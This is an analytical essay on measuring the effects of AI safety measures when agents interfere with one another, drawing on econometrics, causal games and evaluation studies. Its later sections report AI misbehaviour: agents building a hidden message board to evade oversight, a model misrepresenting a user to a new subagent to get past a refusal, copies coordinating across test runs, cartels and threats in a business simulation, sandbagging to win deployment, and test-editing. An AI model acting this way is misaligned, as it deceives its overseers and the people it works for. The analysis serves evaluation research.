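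Another possible cause is that linked firms resemble each other for reasons unrelated to influence. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), a study of census data, gives the example of neighbouring districts that share a labour market, a local government and local media. If a regression leaves out such shared conditions, the estimate of ρ can include their effect. Geniaux produced this error on purpose by preventing a model from attributing geographic patterns to the characteristics that caused them. The model then estimated a nonzero ρ in every simulated dataset, although the true value was zero. Maté built the network from firms' characteristics, so linked firms are probably alike. If the estimation left those characteristics out, the estimate of ρ would be too high.

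Whatever the cause, errors this large are avoidable. *A Flexible Spatial Autoregressive Modelling Framework for Mixed Covariates* (2018) reports an average error of about −0.008 in simulations of a related model with only 150 units and ρ also at 0.4.

Maté correctly writes that the equilibrium effect has a larger error because it combines the errors in β and ρ. Maté also writes that this larger error doesn't reflect a failure of estimation, but an estimate of 0.703 for a true value of 0.4 is such a failure. That misestimate also accounts for most of the apparent difference between the two effects. The average estimates, 0.968 and 1.126, differ by 0.158, while the true values differ by only 0.037.

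The error matters much more for the system effect. Putting the average estimates into β/(1 − ρ) gives about 3.3, roughly twice the true value of 1.67. When ρ is close to 1, the divisor is close to zero, so a moderate error in ρ can cause a very large error in the system effect.

The results also do not support Maté's claim that feedback magnifies the damage when treatment is linked to productivity. Maté points out that the error in the equilibrium effect is then 3.9 times the error in β. With exogenous treatment the ratio is only 2.8, but all three errors are slightly larger. The ratio is higher with linked treatment because the error in β shrinks proportionally more than the error in the equilibrium effect.

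Outside a simulation, researchers also have to choose W, the table of who affects whom. Debarsy and Le Gallo (2025), in *Identification of Spatial Spillovers*, a critical review on which Maté builds, warn against blindly relying on a W based purely on geography. They also object that researchers commonly let the data select a model and then treat spillovers as a by-product of that model. Maté's definitions don't depend on the simulation, so they hold despite its problems. But those problems do show that knowing the right formula and the right network is not enough to get the right number.

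### Why distant treatments matter

How much a researcher has to know depends on whether interference occurs through other units' treatments or through their outcomes, a distinction Imbens makes. If a person's risk of infection depended only on their own vaccination and the share of their contacts who are vaccinated, that share would contain everything relevant about other people's treatments. Statisticians call such a summary an exposure mapping, and much of the research on interference assumes that the researcher knows the right one.

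Menzel shows that this assumption generally fails when units' outcomes affect one another. One reason is that a summary covering only direct neighbours leaves out the effects of more distant firms. Even if every firm responds only to its direct neighbours, the series contains W³, W⁴ and so on, which connect firms three, four or more steps apart. For example, if four firms stand in a row and each passes 0.4 of any change on to the next, a treatment that raises the fourth firm's outcome by 1 raises the first firm's by 0.4³, or 0.064, before any feedback.

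Menzel also gives an extreme case in which the measured effect depends on whether one distant person is treated. A disease enters a population through a single unknown person and infects every contact who lacks protection. If that person happens to receive a working vaccine, there is no outbreak and an experiment will find that the vaccine makes no difference to anyone else, but otherwise the same experiment may find a large benefit. Menzel therefore defines each effect given who else received the treatment, and the paper estimates averages of these effects.

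The other reason is that neighbours differ. Suppose A competes with two agents, B and C, and the same safety measure would remove 10 harmful actions from B but only 1 from C, which seldom gets harmful requests. Treating either one means treating half of A's competitors, but A responds to what its competitors do, and treating B changes that ten times as much as treating C. In Maté's model a researcher could still calculate the right summary, because every firm has the same β and ρ. When responses differ and nobody has measured them, no known formula can calculate the effect that reaches A from a list of which agents were treated.

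Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, study the effect of slightly raising the share of units that receive a treatment. They show that a researcher who uses a wrong summary still estimates the best approximation to this effect that the summary allows, but they don't claim that every summary gives a close approximation. They also consider treatments that spread both through local contacts and through the whole market, as cash gifts may do. In the class of models they study, a method designed for one of these kinds of spillover still measures that kind correctly in large samples when it ignores the other, though neither method alone gives the total effect.

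Comparing units within one network may not be enough to estimate the total effect. Menzel proves that in a smooth, stable and fully connected network, who is treated affects the later rounds of response almost entirely through a single number that is the same for every unit. One experiment produces only one value of that number, so comparing units can't reveal its effect.

Menzel's smoking example shows how much such a comparison can miss. In a school of 100 students, 20 always smoke. The other 80 are followers, who smoke only if more than half of the other students do. A treatment stops a follower from smoking regardless of what others do, but doesn't stop the 20. If everyone smokes at first and 40 followers receive the treatment, the remaining 60 students keep smoking because they are still a majority. If 60 followers receive it instead, the remaining 40 students are no longer a majority,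 so the 20 untreated followers also stop, and the number of smokers falls to 20. Researchers who then compared treated with untreated followers would find that neither group smokes and conclude that the treatment had no effect.

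## What can be held fixed when the other units are AI agents?

In Maté's model each firm's outcome is a single number, such as how much it produces, so holding the other firms fixed means keeping those numbers unchanged. But an AI agent takes actions, has a policy that produces them, and usually has a developer who can change the policy. Someone who tests A and reports that B "stayed the same" could mean B's actions, its policy, or its developer's behavior. Which of these is held fixed can determine whether A's safety measure looks helpful or harmful.

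There is no standard list of the options, but it is natural to order them by how much freedom the other agents have. In the table, A's safety measure again stops 10 harmful actions, and the other numbers are made up.

| What stays fixed | What happens after A changes | Change in harmful actions by all agents |
|---|---|---|
| B's actions | B repeats what it did before | 10 fewer |
| B's policy | Clients take the 10 requests to B, whose existing policy accepts 6 of them | 4 fewer |
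| The set of agents and the links between them | B's developer retrains B to accept all 10 | No change |
| None of these | Another company launches an agent, C, which accepts all 10 and attracts 5 more from new clients | 5 more |

Each row needs a different test. To fix B's actions, a tester can replay B's recorded messages or write a script. To fix B's policy, the tester runs a live copy of B with the same model and instructions, and resets its memory before each run. To let the policy adapt, the tester needs B's developer, or someone playing that part, who sees the results and can change B. The last row needs something close to a real market, where anyone can launch an agent or block one. Maté's three counterfactuals all hold the links between firms fixed, so none of them covers the last row.

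### Why a recording can mislead

Recorded actions take little compute to replay, and they are the same in every run. But a recording can't react to anything new that A does. For example, if the safety measure leads A to ask B where a product came from, and the old A never asked, the recording contains no answer.

Researchers who study repeated games met this problem when they scored learning programs. The usual score, regret, is how much better a program would have done with the best alternative actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) points out that regret loses much of its meaning if the opponent reacts to what the program does, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have behaved the same way after the alternative actions. The paper proposes policy regret, which takes into account how the opponent would have responded to those actions.

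The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other or to defect. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years.

Suppose the two players play many rounds. One always cooperates, and the other cooperates in the first round and then copies the first player's previous move. Both serve one year per round. Now replay the copier's recorded moves against a player who always defects. The recorded moves are all cooperative, so defecting seems to save a year per round. A live copier would start defecting in the second round, and the player would serve two years per round from then on. The replay makes defecting look like an improvement when it is a mistake, even though the copier's policy is the same in both cases.

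*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some environments, any way of playing that does well on one of these scores does badly on the other. A recording therefore doesn't always approximate a live opponent, even roughly, and a longer recording won't necessarily help.

Recordings are still useful for tracing an effect through a group of agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) describes a method that compares three versions of events. For a group made up of A, B and a third agent, C, the first version includes the change to A and the second doesn't. In the third, A and C act as they did without the change, but B acts as it did with the change. The difference between the third version and the second is the part of the effect that passes through B alone. A tester can run all three versions with copies of AI agents in a simulation, whereas a study of people needs a good deal of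 modelling because the same events can't be rerun.

### When does B stop reacting and start adapting?

A live copy of B with a fixed policy can respond to A, but only in the ways its policy already allows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. By this definition, such a copy is usually not an agent. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent either. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

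The same reasoning applies to a trained AI model whose developer has stopped training it. If B runs on such a model and keeps no memory, it can only react on its own, but B and its developer together can adapt.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest a practical way to tell the two kinds of response apart. They imagine a mouse that repeatedly starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese usually in the right-hand square. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single trial, the mouse will still go right because it can't know the cheese has moved. If the experimenter moves the cheese in every trial, the mouse learns to go left. The single trial shows what the mouse's existing policy does in a new situation, and the repeated trials show which policy the mouse ends up with. In the marketplace, the single trial is like giving A its safety measure for an afternoon, and the repeated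 trials are like leaving it in place for a year.

A's safety measure must stay fixed for longer if B responds to more of A's past behavior. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents that choose their policy by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last few policies. If the rule uses the last m rounds, the opponent's response settles once the learner has kept the same policy for m rounds. So if B's developer sets B's policy based on A's behavior over the last six months, A's safety measure has to run unchanged for six months before anyone can measure B's full response. If the developer changes how it makes these decisions, B's response may not settle in that time.

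### Causal games

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed a notation that distinguishes a fixed policy from an adapting one. Their models, called causal games, are diagrams with three kinds of variable. Chance variables are what no agent controls, decision variables are the agents' choices, and utility variables are their payoffs. Arrows show which variables influence which. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

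The main example is a hiring game adapted from a classic model in economics. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. Temperament is the chance variable, going to university and offering the job are the decisions, and each side has a payoff. The system observes whether the worker went to university but not the worker's temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision.

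This diagram doesn't show why the firm uses a particular hiring rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a node for each variable. For a decision, the added node is the rule the agent uses to make it. For any other variable, it contains the numbers that govern that variable, such as the 50% chance that a worker is lazy. Arrows between the added nodes show what each rule depends on. For example, the firm's best rule depends on the worker's rule, because a degree is evidence of hard work only if hard-working people are more likely to get one.

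Someone can then change the game either before or after the agents choose their rules. A post-policy intervention changes one of the original variables after they have chosen. If someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know, the firm applies the rule it already had. To calculate the result, one solves the game and then changes it. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the added nodes before the agents choose, so they choose their rules knowing about it. In this case, one changes the game before solving it.

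"Pre" and "post" refer to what the agents know when they choose their rules. The order of moves is the same in both cases, with the firm making its offer after the worker decides whether to go to university.

### A lottery for university places

In the hiring game, a job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker and loses 2 if it hires a lazy one. It loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker and loses nothing if it rejects a lazy one.

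In one of the game's equilibria, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. Hiring a worker of unknown temperament gives the firm ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 on average, while rejecting one gives it −0.5. The worker's payoff is 5, from getting a job without paying for university.

The firm's rule also has to cover graduates, although none ever apply. How the rule treats them doesn't affect the firm's payoff, so suppose it rejects them.

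Now a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. University costs 1.5 on average, so the lottery costs the average worker 0.75.

If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree reveals nothing about temperament. It hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is:

5 − 3/4 = 17/4, or 4.25

If the firm doesn't know, its existing rule rejects every graduate, so only half the workers get a job. Hammond and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their payoffs:

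5 × 1/2 − 3/4 = 7/4, or 1.75

The same lottery therefore lowers the worker's payoff by 0.75 if the firm knows about it and by 3.25 if it doesn't. When the lottery is hidden, the firm's average payoff also falls, from 0.5 to zero, and the firm would change its rule if it knew. The worker's payoff of 7/4 depends on the rule for graduates. Across all the game's equilibria, the worker's payoff under a hidden lottery ranges from 7/4 to 17/4.

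The firm can't adapt under either Maté's partial equilibrium or a post-policy intervention. Maté's partial equilibrium holds the other units' outcomes fixed, which here means that the firm goes on hiring everyone. Under a post-policy intervention, the firm's actions can still change, because only its rule is fixed and the rule can produce different actions when different people apply.

| What stays fixed | What the firm does | Worker's average payoff |
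|---|---|---|
| The firm's actions, as in partial equilibrium | Hires everyone, as it did before | 4.25 |
| The firm's rule, as in a post-policy intervention | Hires people without a degree and rejects graduates | 1.75 |
| Neither, as in a pre-policy intervention | Finds that it should still hire everyone | 4.25 |

The top and bottom rows agree only because the firm's best response to the lottery happens to be what it was already doing. Still, they show that a more realistic test doesn't always give a more accurate answer. A tester who wanted to know the effect after adaptation would get the right answer using a recording of the firm, but a wrong one using a live copy of its hiring system.

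The example also shows that a policy can contain a harmful rule that nobody has seen in use. The firm had always been ready to reject graduates, but its records showed only that it hired everyone. Likewise, B may have a settled way of treating clients whose requests another agent has refused. If A never used to refuse anyone, B's history won't reveal this, but a live copy of B would.

### When the treated agent adapts too

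The lottery replaces the worker's rule completely, but many safety measures only limit what an agent can do. The agent or its developer then looks for the best policy within that limit. If A can no longer write fake reviews, its developer might train it to write real but misleading advertisements.

Hammond and colleagues model a measure of this kind, a proposal by Britain's financial regulator to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In their model, two insurers use pricing algorithms, and 28% of customers never switch. Before the ban, the insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Hammond and colleagues calculate that after the ban, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other £250. Customers end up about £29 worse off on average, although the regulator expected them to gain.

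However, these new prices are not an equilibrium. Switching costs a customer £38, so at £288 and £250 the more expensive insurer's customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper insurer could cut its price to £249 and win all those willing to switch. If they leave, the more expensive insurer could keep them by charging £287. The case is a good example of how to pose the question, but it doesn't establish that the ban would hurt customers.

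### Who knows about the safety measure

Hammond and colleagues assume that either every agent knows about an intervention when choosing its policy or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent know about some interventions and not others. In its calculation, agents who won't learn of an intervention choose their policies first, and those policies are held fixed. The intervention then takes effect, and the agents who know about it choose theirs. The paper proves that any combination of who knows about which interventions can be broken down into stages like these.

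One of their examples is about commitment, in which an agent binds itself to a policy in advance. A leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top pays the leader one more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects top and chooses left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower does better with right, and the leader gets 3. If the leader makes the same commitment in secret, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets only 1. (The paper's text gives 2 for the secret commitment, but its own payoff table gives 1.)

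A's safety training is also a commitment, because it makes A refuse business that might have been profitable. Whether A's developer gains or loses from this commitment can depend on whether B's developer knows about it.

Telling only some of the agents can also make things worse for the group. Mishra and colleagues return to the prisoner's dilemma and add a reward that frees both prisoners if both cooperate. Only one prisoner, Alice, hears about it. She wrongly assumes that the other, Bob, knows too, so cooperating now looks reasonable to her. If she cooperates half the time while Bob keeps defecting, they serve an average of 4.5 years between them, up from 4 years before the reward. The 50% rate is an assumption, but any cooperation by Alice raises the total.

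For A's safety measure, there are three main cases:

- **Announced.** A's developer publishes what it has done. B's developer and the clients can all choose their policies again, so the intervention is pre-policy for everyone.
- **Hidden.** B's developer doesn't know, so B keeps its old policy. B's behaviour can still change, because the clients A refuses may turn up at B.
- **Discoverable.** Nobody tells B's developer, but it could work out what has happened from B's sales or from what clients say.

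A measure that changes how A treats its clients is hard to hide from them, since they notice when A refuses. In the realistic version of the hidden case, then, the clients know about the measure and B's developer doesn't. Dishonest clients can start going straight to B, while B still follows a policy its developer chose for a different mix of clients. The stages are designed for mixed cases like this, which neither a purely pre-policy nor a purely post-policy calculation would describe.

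The discoverable case is harder, because B's developer may suspect something without being sure. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams that causal games build on so that each agent can have its own picture of the game, including beliefs about what the others believe. In its example, a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its abilities and will deploy it only if it is honest. The system wrongly thinks that the human is looking for dangerous abilities and that the human can see only the abilities it chooses to show. A highly capable system therefore hides what it can do to get deployed, and the human, who can see its real abilities, rejects it. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the game as either the human or the system sees it, so predicting it requires knowing both pictures.

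A slight suspicion can have the same effect as an announcement. Suppose the firm in the hiring game thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is running a lottery, and is sure that nobody would go to university voluntarily. When the first graduate applies, the firm learns that the lottery exists. It concludes that this graduate is as likely to be hard-working as anyone else and makes an offer, so the worker's average payoff is 4.25, the same as if the firm had known about the lottery from the start. Similarly, a wave of clients complaining to B that A had turned them away would be hard to explain unless A had changed. B's developer might take much longer to work this out from a slow fall in A's sales, which has many possible causes.

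## Which counterfactual do AI safety evaluations assume?

Common kinds of AI safety evaluation differ in how much they let the other agents adapt. The table classifies them by what they hold fixed, using A's safety measure as the example. The last column compares each result with the change in harm across the whole marketplace after everyone has adjusted.

| Evaluation | What stays fixed | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
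|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with one agent | The tasks and the setting, with no other agents | Own effect now | Overstates the benefit if B takes over the harm, understates it if B imitates A |
| Recorded or scripted counterparts | The counterparts' actions | Own effect now | As above, and misses replies to anything new that A does |
| Live simulation with unchanged models | The other agents' policies | Own and system effects after the others react but before they adapt | Overstates the benefit if B's developer would retrain B to take more harmful business, understates it if the developer would train B to refuse |
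| Randomised checks within a run | All policies, and the rule for later checks | The effect of a check on that run's outcome | Overstates the benefit if blocked clients go to another agent, understates it if later checks catch the same mistakes |
| A/B test or staged release | Which copies of A have the measure | The difference between copies with and without it | Overstates the benefit if harm moves to the copies without it, understates it if the benefit spreads to them |
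| Before-and-after comparison | Nothing | The combined effect of the measure and everything else that changed | Either way |

### Fixed requests and simulated people

In the simplest safety tests, testers send a model a harmful request and score its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, reports a high rate of harmless answers to such requests. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke unsafe answers, and found that Astra responded more safely.

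The requests taken from real use were presumably written for earlier models. If Astra refuses a request, the user may reword it or take it to another company's model, and a fixed list of requests can't show either response.

In some security tests, developers let attackers adapt. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. The attackers were adaptive, meaning they adjusted their methods to the model's defences. This comes close to measuring the defences' own effect after adaptation, at least adaptation by attackers. But attackers in a test of one model have no other target, so the result doesn't show whether they would move on to another company's agent.

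Simulated people can respond to what a model does, but not always as real people would. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test of whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell in a range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones.

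If testers run B itself, they can see whether it accepts the clients A refuses, but not whether B's developer would later retrain it.

### Tossing a coin at every step

Some safety measures act during a task, such as having a second model check what an agent is about to do. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out which of these checks help. They tried it on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which a customer-support agent handles orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, a program in effect tossed a coin to decide whether another model, GPT-6 Luna, would review the proposal. Luna could approve the proposal, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Proposals that weren't selected for review went ahead unchanged.

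An ordinary trial would review every step in some runs and no steps in others, which gives a single comparison. If a coin toss decides whether each step is reviewed, the same runs give a comparison for each type of step, because chance alone determines which cancellations, for example, get a review. When the agent ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made success more likely, while the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing steps that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

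Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of a review at a given moment as the average of:

Y(1; π) − Y(0; π)

Y(1; π) is the final outcome of the run if the review happens, Y(0; π) is the outcome if it doesn't, and π is the rule for all later reviews. The review's effect therefore has no definite value until someone specifies π, just as a subsidy's effect has none until someone specifies how far competitors may adjust.

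Suppose an agent makes a mistake in its first step that will ruin the task unless a review at the first or second step catches it. If the second step gets no review, reviewing the first step raises the chance of success from 0% to 100%. If a coin toss decides whether the second step gets a review, the task has a 50% chance of success without the first review, so the first review adds only 50 percentage points. If the second step always gets a review, the first review adds nothing.

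The researchers estimate the effect of a review both when coin tosses decide the later reviews and when there are no later reviews. They also estimate the gain from following a rule throughout a run, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing. To check these estimates of the gain, they ran nine such rules directly, with 456 new runs for each. All nine rules helped by both methods, and for eight the direct result fell within the margin of error of the estimate from the coin-toss data. The check matters because, unlike the estimate with later coin tosses, estimates for a rule nobody has run, or for a review with none after it, require extra assumptions about how effects vary between situations.

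Another experiment used the same method to find when an agent is easiest to corrupt. A coding agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each problem, and some problems had tests that contradicted each other. After each of the first five failures, the agent received at random either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. If the agent's code already passed at least 80% of the tests, the message encouraging rule-breaking raised the rate of rule-breaking by 5.7 percentage points. If the code passed fewer than half, the rise was 0.3 points, which could be chance. The effect also seemed larger after the fifth failure (9.4 points) than after the first (3.3), but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of that difference.

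Within a run, the agent and the simulated customer can respond to a review in any way their policies allow. The policies stay fixed, so no developer retrains an agent after noticing which steps attract reviews. The method also assumes no interference between runs. This is plausible for a benchmark that restores the shop's data each time, but it would fail in the marketplace, where a client whose fake review gets blocked can start again with B.

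The experiments used fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones. Sawarni and colleagues also didn't adjust their margins of error for the number of comparisons. On one benchmark they report results for 49 overlapping groups of steps, and two or three would be expected to show an apparent effect by chance even if reviews had no effect. The researchers recommend using the results to choose which reviews to test in a separate trial.

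### Comparisons in real use

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and the rest the old one. A staged release is similar, except that the company usually chooses who gets the new version first. Both take place in the real market, where B and its developer can respond. But B's response may affect both versions of A, and comparing the versions doesn't measure any part of the response that affects them equally.

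Clients can also move between the two versions. Suppose 200 clients each want a fake review, and half of them first reach copies of A that have the safety measure. Those copies refuse, and the 100 clients try again until they reach a copy without the measure. The copies without it end up writing 200 fake reviews and the copies with it write none, so buyers see as many fakes as before. Because the company knows that each version first receives half the clients, it might double both figures to predict the result for the whole marketplace. It would then conclude that the measure prevents 400 fake reviews, although only 200 clients want one. This kind of comparison instead underestimates the benefit when some of it spreads to the untreated group, as happened with the cash gifts in Kenya.

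Without random assignment, the two groups may also differ from the start. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone. Mythos has looser restrictions in areas such as biology, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. If Mythos users misused the model less, that would not be evidence that looser safeguards are safer.

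A before-and-after comparison that runs long enough includes how everyone responds to a safety measure, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Anthropic found signs that Fable 5.1 might misrepresent users' wishes to other agents slightly more often than the earlier Mythos 5 did. It couldn't attribute the change to the new model, because it had also altered its internal safeguards and the instructions it gave those agents.

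A comparison that ends too early can also make a temporary change look lasting. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. The agents built a hidden message board out of file names in a software system they had broken into. OpenAI cleared the board without realising it was there, but the agents eventually set it up again. A count of their messages just after the clearing would have made the problem look solved.

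### When one test run changes the next

Testers usually run an agent many times and treat each run as a separate trial. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, show that one run can make the next one fail. They replayed pairs of runs that used the same local service, which was cut off from the public internet. The first run asked the service to change a stored value, and the second run started afresh. The change sometimes took effect up to a quarter of a second later, after the second run had begun, and overwrote the value that run needed to succeed.

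The first run spoiled the second in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay. When each run had its own storage, or when the testers waited for the change to finish and then restored the original value, none of 200 pairs were affected. The experiment used actions fixed in advance and no AI model, so it shows how the problem arises but doesn't estimate how common it is.

The same delay can make the score wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala recorded 50 successes out of 200 when they scored each run as soon as it ended, but 200 out of 200 when they waited for the changes to take effect.

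They also read the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly documented how they reset the environment between runs or why they kept it, but only three gave clear evidence that the runs could count as separate trials, and the other seven gave partial evidence. One person classified all the documentation, and a benchmark may have safeguards that its documentation leaves out.

Runs have also affected one another in real tests. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute about an agent that left instructions and files that later runs found and used. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the institute's tests coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

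This kind of leak can bias a test of a safety measure in either direction. The measure will look weaker than it is if runs with it find instructions for cheating left by runs without it. It will also look weaker if runs with the measure leave warnings that make the other runs more careful, because the two groups become more alike. But it will look stronger than it is if only the runs without the measure can find one another's instructions, because they will then cheat more than they would have alone.

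### Few studies isolate the effect of interaction

A test with several agents shows how their interaction contributes to failures only if testers compare it with a test that removes or changes the interaction and keeps everything else the same. In *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 44 works that evaluate such systems. They distinguish failures that would have happened with a single agent from failures that interaction makes worse or creates.

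In 21 of the works, researchers studied failures that could also occur with one agent, and in only 6 of these did they run a single agent for comparison. In 36 works, they studied failures for which a single agent would not be a meaningful comparison, such as secret cooperation between agents. Only 12 of these include a test that varies the relationship in question, for example by cutting some of the links through which agents communicate. (The two groups overlap.)

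The audit mostly covers work on attacks, and only 16 of the 44 works evaluate a defence as well as an attack or failure. Even a good comparison of connected and unconnected agents can't show how interaction changes the value of a safety measure unless it tests both setups with and without the measure. If the measure prevented 10 harmful actions when A was cut off from B but only 4 when they were connected, B's response would account for the difference of 6.

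The set of agents is fixed in 42 of the 44 works. In the other two, agents can start new agents, but only under a single administrator. None of the works covers what happens when another company launches an agent to serve the clients that A turns away.

### What developers report

Anderson claimed in August 2026 that system cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluation. The only exceptions Anderson named were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5. But Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 had also reported a multi-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

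Anthropic's cards from July and September report their multi-agent tests under capabilities, and their tables of contents list no such tests under safeguards, agentic safety or alignment. In the July tests, Anthropic had teams of up to 10 copies of Opus 5 work on the same task, and measured how accurate, fast and expensive they were. A team of 10 scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters that screen for dangerous content, so they provide no evidence about whether those filters work when agents act as a group.

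The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar section, which includes a test where agents rebuild a program from its finished version. All the agents in these teams are copies of one model working towards one goal. B, by contrast, belongs to another company and earns money from clients A refuses. These cards come from a single developer, so they can't confirm Anderson's claim about the rest of the industry.

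The September card gives one example of agents responding to one another, from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. Fable 5.1 had asked a subagent, an agent it had started to do part of its work, to post comments on some computer code. The subagent refused because the request came from another agent rather than the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the comments and wanted them posted. The user had only said "post" and had not written the comments. An automatic permission check blocked the command. A test of the first subagent alone would have recorded its refusal as a success.

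### What a test on one agent can show

Anderson argues that many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other copies. Each copy could behave acceptably on its own task while the copies together did something that none of them should have helped with. Yang and colleagues describe other cases from the research they surveyed, including one in which several truthful reports together lead a group to a false belief.

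Such cases show that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but not how often they do. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same, which suggests that the group made its members behave worse. This evidence is limited, though, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson points out. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models that refuse fewer hacking requests. Measuring the group's influence would require running the same agents without the board.

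Tests on one agent are cheap, and testers can repeat them thousands of times under the same conditions. In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, the cost rose with the number of agents. Testing one agent also makes a fault easier to find. If two copies of A differ only in the safety measure and behave differently on the same tasks, the measure is almost certainly the reason. When a group fails, the cause could be any member or some combination of them, and even a full record of events may not be enough to identify it. Researchers kept such records in 20 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, but only one of those works maps which events depended on which.

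An agent that writes fake reviews when tested alone will probably write them in the marketplace too, so it makes sense to look for this fault with the cheapest test available. Testers can also imitate some group effects with one agent, for instance by showing it invented messages from rule-breaking peers. Anderson accepts that such tests might provoke the same bad behaviour, but argues that they can't show how a larger group would develop.

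When agents are tested individually, a pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because the group may create problems that no member has alone. But a failure doesn't prove the whole system is unsafe. Yang and colleagues note that interaction can also reduce risk, and a second agent that checks the first one's work might catch its mistakes.

A measure that makes one agent more secure can also harm the agents and customers it deals with. Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and other training for running a business, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. The training could have passed a test that measured only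 how well Claude resisted manipulation.

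## What have experiments with interacting AI agents found?

The simplest way to study how AI agents affect one another is to put existing models together and change one thing. The agents can react to the change but are not retrained. Such experiments have found that the same measure can help one group of agents and harm another.

### Safety instructions that backfired in Japanese

For *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations of groups of AI agents in 16 languages. "Iatrogenesis" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment. The first 150 simulations used groups of ten and varied how many agents had instructions meant to make them behave safely. A larger share of instructed agents lowered a score for "collective pathology" by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 standard deviations in Japanese.

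Fukui then tried all 16 languages. The instructions helped in eight, and either made things worse or had no effect in the other eight. In a comparison of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B), the instructions helped in English with all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. The reversal therefore isn't a general fact about Japanese. All three models are also well behind the best current ones.

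The pathology score is a composite of several measures, so a rise in it doesn't show which kind of behaviour became more common. Changes in the score are also given in standard deviations, which compare them with the usual variation between simulations. If groups with the same instructions nearly always behave alike, a small change in what the agents say can equal many standard deviations. The operator of the marketplace where A and B work would want to know how many more buyers get cheated, and 0.77 standard deviations can't be converted into that number.

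The same remark can also mean different things in different languages. Fukui distinguishes defending a particular person from appealing to group harmony, and argues that appeals to harmony can keep the peace while letting someone get away with harm. But in Japanese, where criticism is often indirect, a remark about harmony might be a reprimand. Fukui compares Japanese groups with other Japanese groups, so a scoring error that affected them all equally would cancel out. The comparison would still be biased if the safety instructions made agents talk more about harmony and this was wrongly counted against them.

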